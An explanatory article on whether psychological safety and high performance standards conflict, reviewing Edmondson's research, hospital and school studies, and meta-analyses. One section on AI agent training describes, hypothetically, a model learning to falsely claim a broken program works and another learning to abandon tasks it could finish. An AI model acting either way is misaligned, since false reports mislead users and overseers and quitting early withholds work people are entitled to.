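# Combining psychological safety with high performance standards

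## What do psychological safety and high standards mean?

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up, asking for help or admitting a mistake will not bring punishment or humiliation. Researchers in management and health care study it because organizations mostly learn about their failures from the people who were there, and those people often have reasons to keep quiet. High standards are demanding expectations for the quality and quantity of work. The two can seem to conflict, since a team that forgives every mistake might stop trying to avoid them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem when they train a system to carry out tasks and report the results, because they have to decide what score an honest report of failure deserves.

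### Edmondson's definition and scale

Psychological safety goes back at least to 1965, when Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis argued that people in a changing organization need to feel secure before they can change themselves. The management scholar Amy Edmondson later treated it as a property of teams, defining it in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". An interpersonal risk is a risk to one's standing with other people. Someone who admits an error may look incompetent, which can cost them a promotion or raise if the people watching influence those decisions. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from permissiveness, and also from closeness, because members of a close-knit group may hesitate to disagree with one another.

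Her survey measures the belief with seven statements, which team members rate on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". One reads "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", and another reads "It is safe to take a risk on this team". Agreement with the first indicates low safety, so the scoring reverses it, so that an answer of 2 counts as 6. None of the seven statements mentions deadlines, targets or the quality of the work. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a team's standards are high or low, which is why the popular four-quadrant chart puts safety and standards on separate axes.

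The psychological safety score describes a team, not an individual's personality. Edmondson wanted to know whether people who work together see the same risks in speaking up, whatever their personalities. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Before averaging the answers within each team, she checked that teammates agreed with each other more than with people in other teams. The intraclass correlation measures this agreement. It is near 0 when a person's team doesn't help predict their answer and 1 when all members of each team answer alike. It was .39 for psychological safety and .03 for internal motivation, which is a characteristic of the individual. So about two fifths of the variation in answers about safety was between teams. The rest was within teams, so a high team average can hide a member who is afraid to speak.

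Psychological safety can differ a good deal between teams in the same organization. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) that the effect was not a matter of "organizational culture", since it varied between wards of a single hospital, in groups of typically four to 20 people. She acknowledged that some statements in her scale overlap with trust, and that she could not conclusively separate psychological safety from trust with her data.

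### Standards, accountability, sanctions and fear

"No patient on this ward gets the wrong dose" is a high standard for the work, and a ward can hold to it whether its manager is kind or cruel.

TheorizeIt's *Accountability theory* reproduces Vance, Lowry and Eggett's definition of accountability as a process in which a person may have to explain their actions to someone who has the right to judge them and can attach good or bad consequences. A sanction is a bad consequence, such as a written warning, a lost bonus or dismissal. Under this definition, accountability doesn't have to end in a sanction. For example, a nurse might explain what happened to a manager, and together they might change a procedure.

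People feel fear when they expect harm, and their fear need not match the sanctions a manager hands out. Sarcasm can frighten staff on a ward where nobody has ever received a warning. Edmondson's 1999 paper quotes two nurses from different teams in one hospital. The first said "Mistakes are serious, because of the toxicity of the drugs", and that this was why nobody there was ever afraid to tell the nurse manager. The second said "You get put on trial!" The first nurse held a high standard and treated it as a reason for candor. We can't tell from either quotation how often the managers formally disciplined anyone.

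Edmondson has since tried to correct people who mistake safety for softness. In a Stanford podcast (Abrahams and Edmondson, 2024), she complained that people take the term to mean comfort, or a lack of standards and accountability. She said safety makes it acceptable to admit mistakes but does not necessarily make people feel fine about making them. *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (Edmondson and Kerrissey, 2025) lists six common misconceptions, including that safety means job security and that it requires a trade-off with performance. According to a summary of it on Psych Safety, a website for practitioners, leaders may disagree with what people tell them and should still penalize problematic conduct. Patient Safety Learning quotes the article's claim that superb performance under uncertainty requires a commitment to both standards and safety. Most of this clarifies what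 the term should mean, but it would take evidence from real teams to show whether superb performance requires both and whether safety ever reduces performance.

### One wrong dose, three responses

A nurse gives a patient twice the prescribed dose of a blood thinner, notices an hour later and tells the nurse manager. The manager now needs to respond differently to the report, the error and the employee.

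In their conversation, Abrahams and Edmondson suggest responding to a report of a mistake by pausing, thanking the person for letting you know, and then asking how it happened. Thanking a nurse who reports a dosing error does not imply that the dose was acceptable.

After the error, a doctor needs to examine the patient and someone needs to find the cause. The cause may be that two strengths of the drug are stored side by side in near-identical vials, in which case the remedy is to move one of them and keep the standard the same.

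One bad night is weak evidence about the nurse's overall work. If this is her only such error in four years, the manager may have nothing further to do. If she regularly skips a second check that the ward requires, the manager can retrain, supervise or discipline her, and should be as strict as if an audit had uncovered the habit. Robert Baron, writing in the aviation trade press, repeats a rough estimate, which he traces to the safety researcher James Reason, that only about 10 percent of the actions that contribute to bad events are culpable. If that estimate holds on hospital wards, discipline will seldom be the right response.

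The separation is easier for a manager to see than for a nurse. If the nurse's report starts the inquiry that ends in her being warned, she would have been better off saying nothing, whatever the stated reason for the warning. She will probably judge the manager's promises by what happened to the last colleague who reported something. In Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*, Hannes Leroy, who led a study of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals, described a conflict between insisting that a ward follow its protocols and responding constructively to errors. In his view, a climate of safety needs both.

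### Why better teams can report more errors

A manager who handles error reports well may see the monthly count rise, because the number of errors a team reports is the number it makes multiplied by the share it reports. Suppose one ward makes 20 medication errors in a month and reports 80 percent of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20 percent. The first files 16 reports and the second files 8, so the second ward looks twice as safe even though it made twice as many errors. Good leadership may lower the number of errors and raise the share that people report. When the second effect is larger, the team reports more errors while making fewer. Managers cannot tell from the count alone whether errors or willingness to report changed.

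Edmondson's study of hospital drug errors, published in 1996 and summarized in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found more errors in well-led units, where she had expected fewer. For six months, trained investigators tracked errors in eight units of two urban teaching hospitals through chart reviews, daily visits and confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Error rates tended to be higher in units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly. The correlation was .74, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that both measures ranked the units identically.

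The well-led units may have made more mistakes, or their staff may have hidden fewer. The most telling evidence comes from separating the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The rate of errors known only from voluntary reports correlated .79 with coaching. For errors that chart review also found, which depended less on candor, the correlation was only .31, too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. That pattern fits a difference in reporting. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking was close to the ranking by errors, with one unit noticeably out of place. However, the survey question most directly about openness asked whether a mistake "is held against you". Scored so that higher numbers meant mistakes were held against people less, it correlated .44 with the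 error rate, which was also not significant.

Edmondson conceded in 1996 that her data could not separate actual errors from detected ones. Later accounts leave out this limitation. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, an extract from her 2023 book, she describes the blind ranking as "nearly perfectly correlated" with the error rates. She also cites the question about mistakes as support without mentioning how weak the result was. University of Utah Health goes further and says that the teams with poor communication made more errors and concealed them. That may be true, but the study didn't count undetected errors. It makes a good case that willingness to report varies with the manager, though it covered just eight units.

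### How an AI agent learns from a score

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model at its core is typically a large language model, a program that computes from the text so far how probable each possible next piece of text is. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Reinforcement learning is a way of adjusting the weights by trial and scoring. For an agent whose task is to repair a faulty computer program, one round goes like this:

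1. The model makes an attempt. It opens files, edits code and runs the program, perhaps over dozens of steps.
2. It ends with a report, a message to the user that the program now works or that it does not.
3. A grader examines the outcome. The grader can be another program that runs a set of tests, a second model that reads the report, or a person.
4. The grader gives the attempt a score, for instance 1 for a working repair and 0 for anything else.
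5. The training software changes the weights slightly, so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more probable and the steps in low-scoring attempts less so.

Over many thousands of rounds, the model's behavior drifts toward whatever the grader scores well, which may differ from what the developers intended. Suppose the model attempts the same repair eight times. Three attempts succeed, two fail and end with an admission, and three fail and end with a false claim that the program works. If the grader runs tests and ignores the message, all five failures score 0, so training does not favor admitting a failure over claiming success. If the grader reads only the message and accepts it as true, the three false claims score 1 along with the real repairs, while the two admissions score 0, so training makes false claims more common.

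The developers can change this by giving an admission of failure its own score, but the task doesn't determine what that score should be. One reason to set it at 0 is that a failed repair has no value as a repair. A reason to set it higher is that a user who knows the repair failed can call a programmer, while a user who believes a false claim may put a broken program to work. But if the score is close to 1, stopping after two steps with "I failed" earns almost as much as completing a difficult repair, and earns it every time. The grader will give admissions some score even if the developers never consider what it should be.

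The nurse's case resembles the model's only in structure. In both, one party does the work and reports on it, another responds to the report, and the response shapes the next report. A low score changes the model's weights, but the training procedure does not establish that the model fears the score as a punishment. Findings about hospital wards are therefore not evidence about language models, or vice versa.

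That structure can go wrong in two ways. If admitting a mistake or failure does too much damage to a person's reputation or a model's score, people stay silent and models bluff, as when an agent claims to have completed a task that it hasn't. If the penalty is too small, people may slacken, and a model may learn to give up on tasks it could have completed with reasonable effort. Either problem can look like success on a single measure. A ward with frightened staff reports very few errors, and an agent that gives up on every task never makes a false claim.

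## Why might candor need both safety and accountability?

Managers often worry that psychological safety would mean giving up accountability. In the TEDx talk *Building a psychologically safe workplace*, Amy Edmondson recalls them asking whether they could still "hold people accountable for great results". She tells them they can, because safety and accountability are separate dimensions and a manager doesn't have to trade one for the other. Plotting them on two axes gives a chart with four zones.

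| | Low performance standards | High performance standards |
|---|---|---|
| High psychological safety | Comfort zone | Learning zone |
| Low psychological safety | Apathy zone | Anxiety zone |

Edmondson explains the zones in a passage of her 2018 book that Quartz republished. In the apathy zone, people turn up but put their energy into protecting themselves, reading social media or making each other miserable. In the comfort zone, people like their colleagues and speak openly, but the work doesn't challenge them, so they learn little. The anxiety zone worries her most. She means anxiety about other people, so an employee may be calm about a hard target and still not dare to ask a question about it. In the learning zone, people work together and learn as they go. She says this is also the high-performance zone when the work is uncertain (nobody knows in advance exactly how to do it) or interdependent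 (people rely on each other's work).

### Where the chart came from, and its changing axis

Edmondson notes in *The Fearless Organization* that its chart is a modified version of one she first published in a 2008 Harvard Business Review article, *The Competitive Imperative of Learning*, and used again in her 2012 book *Teaming*. In the article, she was arguing with executives who thought that relentless execution guaranteed good results. Her counterexample was General Motors, which relied for years on centralized control and efficient execution but lost $38.7 billion in 2007.

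According to Streamline Training & Documentation's *Execution-as-Learning* (2008), a summary of the article, she held that fear cripples learning but does little harm to routine work, and may even keep people attentive to a dull task. She has since become more critical of fear. In Your Brain at Work's *Accountability vs. Psychological Safety*, a webinar with the consultant David Rock, she doubted that fear of one's colleagues is ever a great motivator, although fear of missing a deadline or losing a patient could be.

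The safety axis has kept its name, but the name of the other axis varies. The 2018 book calls it "performance standards," while in the TEDx talk Edmondson speaks of "accountability for excellence" and also of motivation. *Psychological Safety and Accountability*, an article from Rock's consultancy, the NeuroLeadership Institute, calls it accountability. In *Amy Edmondson on Psychological Safety & Intrinsic Motivation*, Rabesandratana asked how safety and motivation were connected, and Edmondson answered that the axis could "just as easily" be intrinsic motivation, the wish to do the work for its own sake.

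In the webinar, Edmondson defined accountability as "psychological ownership", an internal commitment to doing a good job. This differs from the ordinary sense of having to answer for what you do. Staff at a call center that records every call and docks pay for shortcuts must answer for their work but may not care about it at all, while a volunteer lifeboat crew may care intensely and answer to almost nobody. Edmondson's definition would put the call center low on the accountability axis and the lifeboat crew high, whereas a researcher who counted audits and penalties would place them the other way round.

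### From a problem to a report

Edmondson and Singer (2008) argue in *Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance* that complex, interdependent work produces small failures even when people are competent, and that these failures are often early signs of a large one.

The people doing the work usually see the trouble first. Edmondson told Rock about 16 cardiac surgery teams learning to operate through a small incision. The surgeon could no longer see everything directly. If a clamp inside the patient slipped, it was visible only on live X-ray images, so a nurse or anesthesiologist might have to tell the surgeon to stop. A nurse on one team said this would feel impossible, and that she might whisper it to a junior doctor instead. Nurses on other teams said that of course they would speak up. Careful reviews after each operation made no difference to performance, though Edmondson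 had expected them to separate the better teams. The more effective teams thought aloud during the operation, while there was still time to act.

Fear keeps workers from reporting problems. Edmondson and Singer point out that a worker who encounters a problem can either work around it, probably unnoticed, or tell someone who could fix the cause, which exposes poor performance. Because organizations usually reward success and punish failure, working around the problem is the sensible choice for the worker even when it is bad for everyone else.

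People who are no longer afraid to speak up still need a reason to do so. Someone who doesn't care whether the work is good has little reason to look for problems and even less to fix them. High standards can give people that reason, though Edmondson and Singer's article offers less support for this claim than for the claim that fear does harm.

### A late software project in four teams

A team of six has promised a new billing system for 1 June. On 20 April, one of the programmers works out that moving the old customer records into it will take ten weeks instead of the planned four. Testing will take another two weeks, so the system will be ready in the middle of July.

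In the apathy zone, she says nothing, and her manager doesn't learn about the delay until a customer asks about the new system in June. The manager ridicules people who bring bad news, and nobody much minds when the system is finished, so by speaking up she would be taking a risk for a date she doesn't care about.

In the comfort zone, she tells the team that afternoon. Everyone sympathizes, somebody says the plan was always optimistic, and they carry on as before. The sales staff keep promising customers 1 June because nobody thinks to tell them otherwise.

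In the anxiety zone, the deadline matters a great deal, and the last programmer to report a delay was reprimanded in front of the whole office. A programmer who is now behind works late, marks her task as on schedule and skips most of the testing. Either the team discovers the delay at the end of May, too late to change much, or the system goes live on time and sends people the wrong bills.

In the learning zone, she tells the manager that afternoon, and the manager thanks her and asks what would help. Together they find that only a third of the customers on file are still active. Moving those records will take a little over three weeks, so the system can open for active customers on 1 June and add the rest later. The team still insists on correct bills. The manager also asks why the estimate was so far off, since there may be others like it. Alan Mulally responded to bad news in much the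 same way when he ran Ford. According to the University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations*, he thanked the first member of his team to speak up and asked, "What can we do to help you out?"

The programmer in the comfort zone was as candid as the one in the learning zone. That fits Edmondson's description of comfortable teams as open, and it suggests that safety may be enough for candor about problems people already know of. Standards matter before and after the report, because they give the programmer a reason to recalculate the estimate in April and the manager a reason to act on what the programmer reports.

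### Independence and interaction

Edmondson's chart combines two claims, either of which could be true alone. The first is that safety and standards are independent, so a team can have one without the other. The second is that they interact, so each is worth more when the other is present.

Researchers could test whether safety and standards are independent by measuring them separately in many teams and counting how many teams fall into each of the four zones. Reasonable numbers in all four would support independence. If nearly every team were in the comfort or anxiety zone, the managers who fear a trade-off would be right. If nearly every team were in the apathy or learning zone, the two measures might be measuring a single thing, such as good management. Rock comes close to that view when he says that people can't have proper psychological safety without accountability, because taken literally,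 this would leave the comfort zone empty.

An experiment could show whether changing psychological safety changes performance standards, or the reverse. In an interview with Rabesandratana, Edmondson described a study in which researchers randomly assigned some managers to hold half-hour conversations about priorities with each of their staff. Psychological safety had risen a month later. Measuring standards before and after a change like that would show whether they fell as safety rose. Demanding more may also make staff less candid about what is possible if managers stress hitting targets above all. Edmondson said in the same interview that people then set themselves low targets to be sure of meeting them.

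The interaction claim is about results. Suppose that researchers score each team's work out of 100, and that a team low on both safety and standards averages 40. Safety alone adds 10 points and standards alone add 15. With *S* and *H* standing for safety and high standards, each 0 when low and 1 when high, the average score is

40 + 10*S* + 15*H* + *d* × *S* × *H*

where *d* is the interaction, the extra effect of having both. If *d* is 0, a team with both scores 65, and safety is worth 10 points whatever the standards are. If *d* is 15, the team scores 80, and safety is worth 25 points to a team with high standards. If *d* is −8, the team scores 57, and safety is worth only 2 points to it. The team with both comes out on top in all three cases. So finding that the best teams have both safety and standards does not show that each raises the value of the other. Researchers have to compare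 all four groups and estimate *d*.

Edmondson says in *How fearless organizations succeed* that safety takes off the brakes but isn't the fuel. A car without fuel won't move even with the brakes off, so her comparison implies a large positive *d* and almost no benefit from safety alone. She and Michaela Kerrissey make the stronger claim that top performance requires both. That claim would be false if many frightened teams did excellent work under uncertainty, even if *d* were positive on average.

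The results also take time to appear. Edmondson and Singer warn that learning something new often lowers performance at first. In *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations*, Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues (2022) separately measured psychological safety and how accountable people felt, and followed performance over time. Testing whether the effect of safety depends on accountability requires this kind of data.

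### Replies to common misreadings

In *Psychological Safety Does Not Equal "Anything Goes"*, Edmondson calls the idea that safety means low standards "a very sticky misperception" and expects it to last. Several other misreadings in her 2025 article with Kerrissey come from people who use the term to shield themselves. *Six Misconceptions About Psychological Safety* (2025), a summary from the newsletter The Marshall Memo, describes a health care executive who said he felt psychologically unsafe because a colleague hadn't backed his idea in a meeting. Edmondson and Kerrissey reply that safety is an environment for the whole team, not a gift to one member. They also separate safety from niceness. Psych Safety's summary of the article gives the example of President Kennedy's advisers, who kept their doubts about the Bay of Pigs invasion to themselves in 1961. Kennedy then set up a process that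 forced disagreement into the open for the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later, which probably made those meetings less pleasant.

Two of the misconceptions are about where safety comes from. Edmondson and Kerrissey think that neither a law nor a company policy can create it, and that any team can build it without waiting for senior leaders. Their example of a law is a 2024 Rhode Island bill that would have let employees sue over psychological safety. (Psych Safety reports that the bill stalled in the state senate, while Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety* reports that the senate passed it.)

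Edmondson and Kerrissey's reply about job security is less convincing. When Google laid off 12,000 people in 2023, an employee said at a company meeting that the layoffs broke the company's commitment to psychological safety. Edmondson and Kerrissey fairly answer that safety never meant protection from layoffs. They add that the employee's willingness to speak up showed that safety existed. One person speaking up is weak evidence of that, since people also speak up when they are angry or think they have little left to lose. Both disclose paid consulting work for Google.

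### Can any result count against the model?

If a company makes its teams safer and their work gets worse, a defender of the model can always blame low standards rather than too much safety. Lean Blog's *No, You Can’t Have Too Much Psychological Safety at Work* (2024) makes this argument, saying the real question is whether leaders pair safety with clear expectations and accountability. When Rock asked whether there might be a "sweet spot" for safety, beyond which people talk too much, Edmondson similarly answered that oversharing was "a discipline problem" and not a safety problem. She may be right, but if every bad outcome in a safe team is blamed on low standards, no outcome can show that a team had too much safety. Peter Cappelli, a management professor whose own research points to a limit in routine jobs, told Knowledge at Wharton he was surprised that people assumed there was no limit.

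The name of the second axis keeps changing, which makes the problem worse. Edmondson told the Association of American Medical Colleges that holding people accountable through fear produces only "the illusion of accountability". If a frightened team with strict targets fails, a defender of the model can say either that it lacked safety or that it never had real accountability.

The best way to test the model is to choose the measures before anyone knows the results. Researchers can have someone rate each team's safety and standards in January, using fixed definitions, and look at its performance in December. A team that rated high on both but did badly would then count against the model, because nobody could lower its rating for standards afterwards. Critics of safety also need to choose their measures in advance. *Slacking Off in Comfort* found lower effort in safe groups and attributed this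 to reduced accountability, but Psych Safety's summary of the study points out that the researchers hadn't measured accountability.

Edmondson also made a testable prediction in her TEDx talk, that psychological safety is "fun to have, but not necessary" where work involves neither uncertainty nor interdependence. If safety improved the results of people doing routine work alone as much as it improved those of surgical teams, it would have to be helping through something other than early warnings. Here too, researchers would need to rate the work's uncertainty and interdependence beforehand. Otherwise, a defender could explain away any failure by saying that the work was too routine.

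Even with good measures, the reply that standards were too low holds only if safety didn't lower them. If a manager makes a team safer and people then feel less answerable for their work, the manager has traded standards for safety, whichever axis the loss appears on.

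## Do teams with both perform better?

Teams with more psychological safety tend to perform better, but few of the studies behind that finding also measured standards. Most of the research therefore shows how much safety helps on average across teams with high and low standards, but not whether it helps more when standards are high, as the four-quadrant chart implies.

### The average relation with performance

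*Psychological Safety*, a meta-analysis by Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups, giving larger studies more weight. In 33 samples with 2,802 teams, psychological safety correlated .29 with how well teams did their tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .20 to .38. The correlation was .24 before correcting for imprecise questionnaires. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .29 means that about 59 of every 100 teams with above-average safety also perform above average, compared with 50 if safety and performance were unrelated.

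The correlation for individuals was higher, at .43 across 18 samples and 4,061 people, but it depended on how researchers measured performance. It was .40 for subjective measures, such as a manager's rating, and only .07 for objective ones. An employee whose manager thinks well of them may feel safe and get a good rating, whatever the quality of their work. Published studies averaged .54 and unpublished ones .19, which suggests that weak results were less likely to be published. The team figure seems more reliable because neither difference was statistically significant for teams, though unpublished team studies also tended to find weaker correlations.

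Psychological safety correlated more strongly with information sharing (.50) and learning behaviors (.52) than with team performance. This would make sense if safety helps mainly by making people more likely to raise problems, because the team still has to fix those problems before its performance improves.

Frazier and colleagues came closest to measuring both axes of the chart when they compared safety with work engagement, the energy people put into their jobs. Together, the two accounted for 41 percent of the variation in individual performance. Safety added 13 percentage points to what engagement explained alone, and engagement added 10 to what safety explained alone. The 13-point figure is probably too high, because it implies a correlation of about .56 between safety and performance. With the paper's main figure of .43, safety would add only about 5 points. Either way, each predicts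 some of the variation that the other doesn't, but the comparison doesn't show whether safety matters more for the performance of engaged people.

Good performance could also explain many of these correlations. A team that has just had a good year has fewer mistakes to hold against anyone, so its members may feel safe because they performed well. In *Psychological safety* (2024), Capezio, Barends and colleagues reviewed 89 studies for the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, a British professional body, and judged their overall quality "rather low". Most of the studies measured everything at a single point in time. Correlations between psychological safety and team performance ranged from .23 to .71 in the six studies the reviewers listed.

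Seven years later, the reviewers still used Frazier and colleagues' pooled estimate for task performance. A newer meta-analysis, *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, covers how researchers measure safety, not how it affects performance. All 217 of its studies relied on self-reports, and none observed how people behaved.

There is stronger evidence for high standards on their own. According to Capezio and colleagues, many high-quality studies consistently show that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than with easy or vague ones. For new or ill-defined work, however, a goal of mastering the task tends to work better.

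### Which kinds of work benefit most

Edmondson predicted that safety would matter little where work is neither uncertain nor interdependent. Sanner and Bunderson (2015), in *When feeling safe isn't enough*, tested a similar prediction by comparing studies of different occupations. Their meta-analysis of 51 studies covered 17,944 people in 3,687 teams. On average, safety correlated .32 with performance, close to Frazier and colleagues' figure for teams, and .58 with learning.

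Two research assistants matched the jobs in the workplace studies to entries in two American databases that describe what each occupation demands. Sanner and Bunderson used the databases' scores for how complex the work is, how much creativity it needs, and how much sensemaking it needs (working out what is going on when the situation is unclear). They divided the studies at the median for all occupations. The correlation between psychological safety and performance was .36 to .40 in work above the median and .15 to .27 in work below it, depending on the score used. The gap was wider for learning, where the correlations were .64 to .66 above the median and .34 to .39 below it.

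Edmondson was about half right. Psychological safety is less strongly related to performance in simpler work, but it is still related. The three scores also don't measure interdependence, the other part of her prediction.

Most research on psychological safety covers complex, creative work, where safety appears to help most. Of 27 field studies of safety and learning, 78 percent examined work above the median for complexity, and 81 percent examined work above the median for creativity. Sanner and Bunderson therefore expected the published correlations to be larger than those in the working population. For example, a published correlation of .3 between safety and team performance would probably overstate the correlation in supermarket teams.

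The studies of engineers and warehouse crews that Sanner and Bunderson compared differ in pay, education and job security as well as in the complexity of the work, and any of the first three might change how much safety matters. Complex work also doesn't imply high standards, since a research group can tackle a very hard problem and be content with sloppy results. Their comparison found an interaction between safety and the task, but supporting the chart would require evidence of an interaction between safety and standards.

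### Higgins and the New York City schools

Higgins and colleagues looked for that interaction in 545 New York City public schools, using teachers' felt accountability as a proxy for standards. They used more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers over three years. The city was pressing teachers hard to improve results, and nobody was sure how to do it.

The researchers measured performance by whether a school met Adequate Yearly Progress, a target under federal law based mostly on pupils' test results. They adjusted for earlier performance, the school's physical safety, and differences between pupils such as poverty, disability and whether they were still learning English.

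Schools where teachers felt more accountable were more likely to meet the target, but schools with more psychological safety were less likely to. The schools most likely to meet it combined relatively low safety with relatively high felt accountability, which would put them in or near the chart's anxiety zone. The researchers had expected safety to help.

Higgins and colleagues suggested that the explanation lies in what teachers pay attention to. Without accountability, a comfortable school may turn into a "complaining zone" instead of a place to practice. Teachers might talk freely about the timetable without mentioning that half the fourth grade can't do fractions. This is a plausible reason why safety wouldn't help in schools with low accountability, but it doesn't explain why schools with high accountability also did better with less safety.

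Monica Higgins, the lead author, had earlier described the findings differently. Her slides, which the Wexner Foundation put online, list the paper as forthcoming. In them, she marked as confirmed the hypothesis that safety and accountability together would improve school performance over time. She wrote that safety had "an accelerating effect" on the benefit of felt accountability. She did not mark the hypothesis that safety would help on its own.

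The slide and the paper can both be right about the interaction. Suppose that schools met the target at these rates, in percent:

| | Low felt accountability | High felt accountability |
|---|---|---|
| High psychological safety | 48 | 68 |
| Low psychological safety | 60 | 75 |

In these invented figures, accountability adds 20 points in the safer schools and 15 in the others. The interaction *d* is therefore +5, meaning that safety strengthens the effect of accountability. But safety by itself lowers the figure by 12 points, so the best schools are still those with low safety and high accountability. If *d* were −5, the top right figure would be 58 and the same schools would still be best. The ranking in the published abstract therefore doesn't show whether *d* was positive. Only the slide shows its direction.

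The published result contradicts the slide, which would lead a manager who read nothing else to conclude that schools did best with both. The December 2020 version, *When is Psychological Safety Helpful?* (Higgins, 2020), already reported low safety with high accountability as the best combination. The slide also lists 20,000 teachers, too few to have produced 170,000 responses in three annual surveys. It may describe an earlier analysis or contain a mistake, so the published ranking deserves more weight.

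### How far the school result reaches

"Relatively low" safety in these schools meant a score of about 2.6 on a four-point scale, slightly above the middle. The study therefore compares moderate safety with high safety, and can't show how schools perform when teachers are terrified of the principal. It does count against the idea that more safety is always better.

The outcome is narrow. A pass-or-fail target treats a school that just misses it and a school that falls far short as equal failures. It is also closely tied to felt accountability, because teachers under pressure over test results will probably spend more time preparing pupils for tests. Psychological safety might help more with things the tests don't measure. A 2017 paper by Weiner and Higgins, cited in the same slide deck, found that students were more engaged in their academic work when the adults in a school felt psychologically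 safe.

Teachers also work largely alone. When a teacher explains fractions badly, there is usually no colleague in the room to speak up, so safety has fewer chances to affect the teaching. But Edmondson expected safety to matter where work is either uncertain or interdependent. Higgins and colleagues chose the New York schools partly because they were full of uncertainty, so by Edmondson's reasoning safety should have helped there.

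A school is also much larger than the teams Edmondson had in mind, so its average might hide a mathematics department where people speak openly and an English department where they don't.

Following schools over three years gives better evidence than surveying them once, but nobody assigned schools to have more or less psychological safety. A principal who drills every class for the test might raise the pass rate while making teachers feel more accountable and less psychologically safe. Lower safety would then accompany better results without causing them, and reducing safety at another school would not improve its results.

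### Errors reported by 54 nursing teams

The effects of safety and standards are easier to separate in a hospital ward, because standards should reduce errors while safety should increase the share of errors that nurses report. Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012) surveyed 54 nursing teams about both in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*. Each team had a head nurse and at least three nurses who reported to her, according to Infection Control Today, and the nurses returned their answers in sealed envelopes or a sealed box.

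The standard in this study was the priority a team gave to patient safety. Nurses rated statements such as "In order to get the work done, one must ignore some safety aspects", quoted in The Oncology Nurse's *Staff Medical Errors Impacted by Leadership’s Commitment to Safety*, and agreement with this one meant low priority. For psychological safety, the researchers used statements like Edmondson's about mistakes being held against people. They compared both measures with the number of treatment errors that nurses reported to the head nurse.

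Leroy and colleagues measured the priority teams gave to patient safety separately from their psychological safety. Teams that gave patient safety a higher priority reported fewer errors, and teams with more psychological safety reported more. A single performance score can hide these opposite effects. Suppose a ward makes 40 errors a month and reports 40 percent of them, and a new head nurse then halves the errors and doubles the share reported. The ward still files 16 reports a month, so the total doesn't show either change.

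Fewer reports could also mean that nurses who take the rules seriously are more ashamed of breaking them and hide their errors. If so, one would expect reports to drop most in teams where nurses were most afraid. But the link between high priority and fewer reported errors was stronger in teams with more psychological safety, which makes hiding a less likely explanation.

It's tempting to read the interaction as proof that standards work better in safe teams, but simple arithmetic could produce it. Imagine that giving patient safety a high priority cuts a ward's errors from 40 to 20, whether or not the nurses are afraid. These are the reports that the head nurse would receive:

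| | Frightened ward, reports 20 percent | Safe ward, reports 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Low priority, 40 errors | 8 | 32 |
| High priority, 20 errors | 4 | 16 |

Reports fall by 4 in the ward where staff are frightened and by 16 in the one where they feel safe, though each ward prevents 20 errors. The priority effect looks four times as strong in the safe ward only because staff there report a larger share of errors. Comparing percentages would correct for this, since reports fall by half in both wards.

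Reported errors don't measure how many errors nurses made, so they can't support the claim in The Oncology Nurse's article that the emphasis on safety reduced actual errors as well as increasing reporting. Chart reviews like those in Edmondson's hospital study would help, though they would still miss doses that nobody recorded.

### What the findings mean for the two claims

There is good evidence that psychological safety and standards are separate. If the nurses' answers about both had simply reflected good management, both should have moved error reports in the same direction, but they didn't. There is also little sign that teams have to give up one to get the other. Leroy and colleagues found that both were higher in teams whose head nurse followed the safety rules she asked others to follow. PSNet's *A study of error reporting by nurses* (2023), which summarizes a survey of more than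 650 nurses and nurse managers, describes both a strong safety climate and psychological safety as important for speaking up.

Safety and standards may tend to occur together. Frazier and colleagues found that psychological safety correlated .51 with role clarity, or knowing what the job requires, in seven samples covering 413 teams. Role clarity isn't the same as a high standard, but it is the closest measure in their team data. If safety correlated that strongly with standards, about a third of teams would still be in the comfort or anxiety zone, above average on one and below average on the other.

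The type of standard probably matters as well, because a sales quota might not raise psychological safety the way a goal of mastering a task can. Capezio and colleagues cite an experiment by Ashauer and Macan in which leaders who set their teams a mastery goal raised psychological safety by .78 of a standard deviation, a large effect.

The interaction claim has much weaker support. Its best evidence may be a 2019 study by Harvey and colleagues, also cited in the review, in which teams that were keen to learn learned only when psychological safety was high. But the study doesn't show that safety and high standards together improve performance, because it looked at teams' keenness to learn and their learning. The interaction in the nursing teams concerned reports, and could come from the arithmetic of reporting.

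The New York study is the most direct test of whether teams with both perform better, and its best schools were not the ones the chart predicts. This is evidence against Edmondson and Kerrissey's claim that top performance under uncertainty requires both, at least where performance means test results and safety is never very low. The result is still consistent with a more modest idea, that accountability limits the harm a very comfortable climate can do, which *The limits of psychological safety* reports for routine work. That would also make *d* positive, but a manager whose staff already felt moderately safe would have no reason to expect better results from making them feel safer.

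## Does high psychological safety reduce effort?

People often work harder when they expect someone to judge the result, so team members who no longer fear criticism may have one less reason to try. Edmondson raised this possibility in 2004, writing that people who are too comfortable with each other may chat at the expense of their work. If that happens often, the two axes of her chart are less independent than they look.

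### Why people might slacken

The idea that psychological safety reduces effort draws on research into social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins demonstrated this tendency in 1979 by asking people to clap and shout as loudly as they could. Each person made less noise in a group than alone. Later studies found that people no longer reduce their effort in a group when they have to answer for their own effort and expect a penalty for doing badly.

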